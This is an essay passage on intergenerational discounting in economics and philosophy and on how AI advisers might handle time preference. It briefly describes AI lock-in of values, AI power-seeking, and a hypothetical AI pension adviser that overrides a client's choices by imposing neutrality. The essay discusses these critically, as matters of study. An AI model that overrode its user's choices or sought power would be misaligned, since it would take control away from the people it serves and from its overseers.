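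The hyperbola in the table has the same problem, because its weights also add up to infinity over an endless future. The two exponential policies avoid it. Neutrality's defenders have several answers, which the philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys in *Discounting for climate change*. One is that humanity will eventually die out, so the real sum is finite. And if infinity does require some discounting, Partha Dasgupta points out that an arbitrarily small rate is enough. Greaves gives the example of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent a year, which would not visibly change the bottom row of the table.

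Arrow also has a version that doesn't depend on a freak opportunity. Suppose every generation can invest, and capital K produces income αK each year. Under the best neutral plan, consumption grows at a rate of α/θ. Capital must grow at the same rate, so people have to save αK/θ out of an income of αK, which is a fraction 1/θ however productive capital is. The estimates Arrow cites put θ at 1.5 or less, which means saving at least two-thirds of income. He calls this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

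Adding pure time preference to the same model changes the fraction saved to (1 − ρ/α)/θ. The values in the table are for capital that earns 5% a year.

| Pure time preference | Share of income saved, θ = 1.5 | Share of income saved, θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 33% |
| 1% a year | 53% | 27% |
| 4.1% a year (δ = 0.96) | 12% | 6% |

Arrow tentatively recommends a ρ of about 1%, but in his model people would still have to save more than half their income. Dasgupta's tiny rate would leave the share at two-thirds. Doubling θ reduces the required saving far more. This supports the economists in Greaves's survey who keep neutrality and conclude that θ must be higher than Arrow assumed. Others reply that technical progress will make later people richer without so much saving.

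Greaves does find the objection especially strong because the people who would benefit from all this saving would already be better off than the people who save. In the neutral plan with a θ of 1.5, consumption grows by about 3.3% a year, so people a century from now would consume 28 times as much as we do. It is hard to see why people alive today should go without for their sake. But the objection is much weaker against measures that protect descendants from ruin, such as a seawall, than against saving that makes rich descendants richer.

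### Value and obligation

Several philosophers in Greaves's survey argue instead that equal welfare can have equal value whenever it occurs, even if no one has a duty to maximise the total. Similarly, a parent may favour her own child without thinking that strangers matter less.

An assistant can apply this distinction by counting a death in 2526 as equal to a death today when it describes a plan's effects, while leaving its user free to decline the sacrifice the plan requires. Imposing neutrality would remove that freedom. For example, an AI pension adviser that took two-thirds of a client's income for future generations would override her considered view of what she owes them, and she would presumably stop using it.

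Arrow similarly suggests that each generation may give its own welfare extra weight but should weight all later generations equally. If the extra weight is tenfold, people living 100 years from now and people living 500 years from now each count for a tenth as much as the present generation. Even such a generation gives people 500 years from now about 73 million times the weight that the self-controlled exponential discounter gives them.

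This pattern has the same form as quasi-hyperbolic discounting with a β of 0.1 and a δ of 1, where each period is a generation. Arrow takes it from a 1968 paper by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak. But a low β here means that the living put themselves first, which they may think they are entitled to do, not that someone has broken her own plan. A program could mistake this moral view for weak self-control.

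The same view could also mislead a program that learned from a country's saving. Each generation controls only what it passes on, so it has to guess what its successors will do with the capital. Arrow reports that, for the usual welfare functions, the resulting saving looks like the plan of a single exponential discounter, although no generation discounts exponentially. The program would fit a δ to the record and conclude that people care less about each successive century, when in fact they care equally about all later centuries.

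Koopmans's original argument applies even with a weight of 0.1, since a tenth of an endless gain is still endless. It would not apply if there were a limit on how much anyone must give up, but such a limit is a rule about obligation and isn't part of any discount function.

### Copying, and what it could make permanent

Copying people's time preferences may well be the modest option when a system manages a single client's savings, because the designers add no views of their own. Its effects are different if the system helps to set up institutions that outlast the people it learned from.

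*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes how one generation's values could last. A government could train an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) to enforce a constitution. The government could store copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that its successors still had the same goals. Leaders who lived indefinitely, or people who designed the next generation's preferences, could have a similar effect.

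An arrangement could become permanent even if it starts out temporary. A government that is secure for 10 years could use that time to secure itself for the next 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". These are conjectures about technology that may not arrive as described. Forethought isn't confident that such events will occur, but thinks they are reasonably likely within our lifetimes.

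Someone who discounts as in the top row has little reason to control what happens in 2526, because she would give up almost nothing today to get her way then. She has just as little reason to avoid controlling it by accident. A system with her weights would accept the loss of all welfare after year 100 in return for about four months of present welfare. If a convenient treaty or property rule also closed off every later option, the system would give that loss almost no weight.

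*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) lists a wrong discount rate among the errors that could make the future lose most of its value. Later generations might use up resources quickly when slower use would achieve more. This could happen without a tyrant, and people living at the time might see nothing wrong.

Patient people may gain influence without anyone's help. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also from Forethought, notes that people who don't discount the future tend to save more, so their share of the world's wealth should grow. In the savings model above, if these neutral savers start with 10% of all capital, everyone else saves as if δ were 0.96, and θ is 1.5, the neutral savers own about 16% after 20 years and about 63% after a century. If lasting institutions take shape within the first 20 years, impatient people will still control most of the wealth that shapes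 them.

Another weakness of waiting for patient people to become rich, regardless of timing, is that someone can be extremely patient about a selfish or mistaken aim, as Forethought points out. For example, a family could save for 300 years to build monuments to itself, which would do nothing for its descendants' neighbours.

### Separating the user's life from everyone else's

In all four rows of the opening table, one rule covers both people's impatience about their own lives and how much weight to give future people. A system could treat these separately. It could help people with their own impatience only when they ask, and treat the weight given to future people as a moral question, which more self-control would not settle.

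If Carol asks for help with her workouts, the assistant can act on the plan she makes in advance. Skalse and Abate proved that rewards learned under one discount function can give the wrong advice under another, so the assistant should first find out how unpleasant exercise is for her. It can't learn anything about δ or her descendants from this request. If she later asks for advice on a bequest, the assistant would need to ask her about w separately.

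*How to Make the Future Better* (2025), another Forethought essay, mentions making an AI system discount the future heavily as a possible safety feature, because a system that cares little about future gains has less to gain from seizing power. A designer could want heavy discounting in the system's own goals and still want its forecasts and advice to give full weight to people in 2526. If a single parameter controlled both, making the system safer in this way would make it a worse adviser about the long term.

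Separating the questions still leaves w without a value. The designers could keep it uncertain and average over the possibilities, but the most patient view would then dominate the average at long distances, just as the most patient resident dominates a city's. Suppose they think there is a 99% chance that the second row of the table is right and a 1% chance that neutrality is. The average weight on year 500 is then 0.01, about 7 million times the figure in the second row. Someone who considers neutrality a mistake could fairly object that nearly all of this weight comes from a view the designers think has only a 1% chance of being right.

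Toby Ord, in *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, looks for comparisons that everyone can accept whatever their view of discounting. One simple test is to compare two plans' total benefits up to each date. If plan A's total is never below plan B's, then A is at least as good as B under every rule whose weights never rise with delay, which includes the rules in all four rows. For example, a plan that brings 5 extra units next year and loses 3 in a century passes, because its lead falls from 5 to 2 and stays at 2.

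If the later loss is 8 units, the lead ends at 5 − 8 = −3. A neutral system rejects the plan, while a system that copies human discounting approves it, because the second system values the gain at 5 × 0.67 ≈ 3.4 and the loss at only 8 × 0.012 ≈ 0.1. A system that finds such a conflict can show people what they disagree about. But any plan that requires a sacrifice now for a benefit later fails the test in its first year, and discounting matters most for such plans.

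### Uncertainty, reflection and review

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that AI systems should try to satisfy human preferences while remaining unsure what those preferences are. Such a system has a reason to ask before it acts and to accept correction, which protects a user whose β it has misjudged.

A system's uncertainty about human preferences gives less protection to people who aren't born yet, because living people supply all the answers it learns from. After enough questions, the system could become nearly certain that living people give year 500 a weight of a billionth. That wouldn't settle whether later people deserve more weight. A designer who wants the system to remain uncertain about this has to represent the question separately from living people's preferences.

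If people discount their descendants' interests because of poor imagination, the extra knowledge and thought in Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition might correct this. But *Convergence and Compromise* doubts that reflection would bring everyone to the same answer, even with AI advisers far more capable than any human. People start from different intuitions and would choose different ways to reflect, for example by giving more or less weight to a simple theory over a strong gut feeling. Many might decline to follow a wiser version of themselves if its conclusions seemed alien.

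The essay doesn't assume that longer thought would favour neutrality, either. After explaining why patient values may gain ground, it adds, "Perhaps it's right to discount future value!" This is a notable concession from writers in the longtermist tradition, which gives great moral importance to the far future. They suggest that groups with different rates of pure time preference could trade, with the impatient taking more resources early and the patient taking more later. This could suit both groups better than a single compromise rate. But people who don't exist yet can't bargain, so they depend on someone in the patient group wanting the later resources for their sake.

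Forethought's more practical suggestion is to avoid permanent decisions while nobody knows the answer. *How to Make the Future Better* proposes that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. It quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution and law naturally expired after 19 years. Its modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. The members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

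The same essay argues that AI systems should learn not only good values but also good ways of revising them. A slightly wrong method of moral reasoning may correct itself, whereas slightly wrong values tend to preserve themselves. For time preference, this favours a system that stores the weight it gives later people as a provisional judgment, along with the reasons for it, over one that stores a fitted δ. Forethought expects companies to resist this approach because they want models whose moral judgments are predictable. It also acknowledges that a system with its own values may be harder for people to control.

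Under Jefferson's rule, expiry dates protect the people of 2045 from the impatience of people today, but people in 2526 could still be harmed by the impatience of people in 2045. If every generation renews the same discount rate, distant people do no better than they would under a permanent one.

Review also helps only with decisions that someone can still undo. A city can change its zoning after 19 years, but it can't refreeze an ice sheet or cheaply remove carbon dioxide from the air. Preferring reversible choices therefore means leaning towards preservation, which requires sacrifices from people alive today. If the sacrifice is small, a system could reasonably recommend preservation without settling on a value for w. If it is large, the system should tell the people making it how much weight the recommendation gives to later generations, and let them decide whether they accept that weight.
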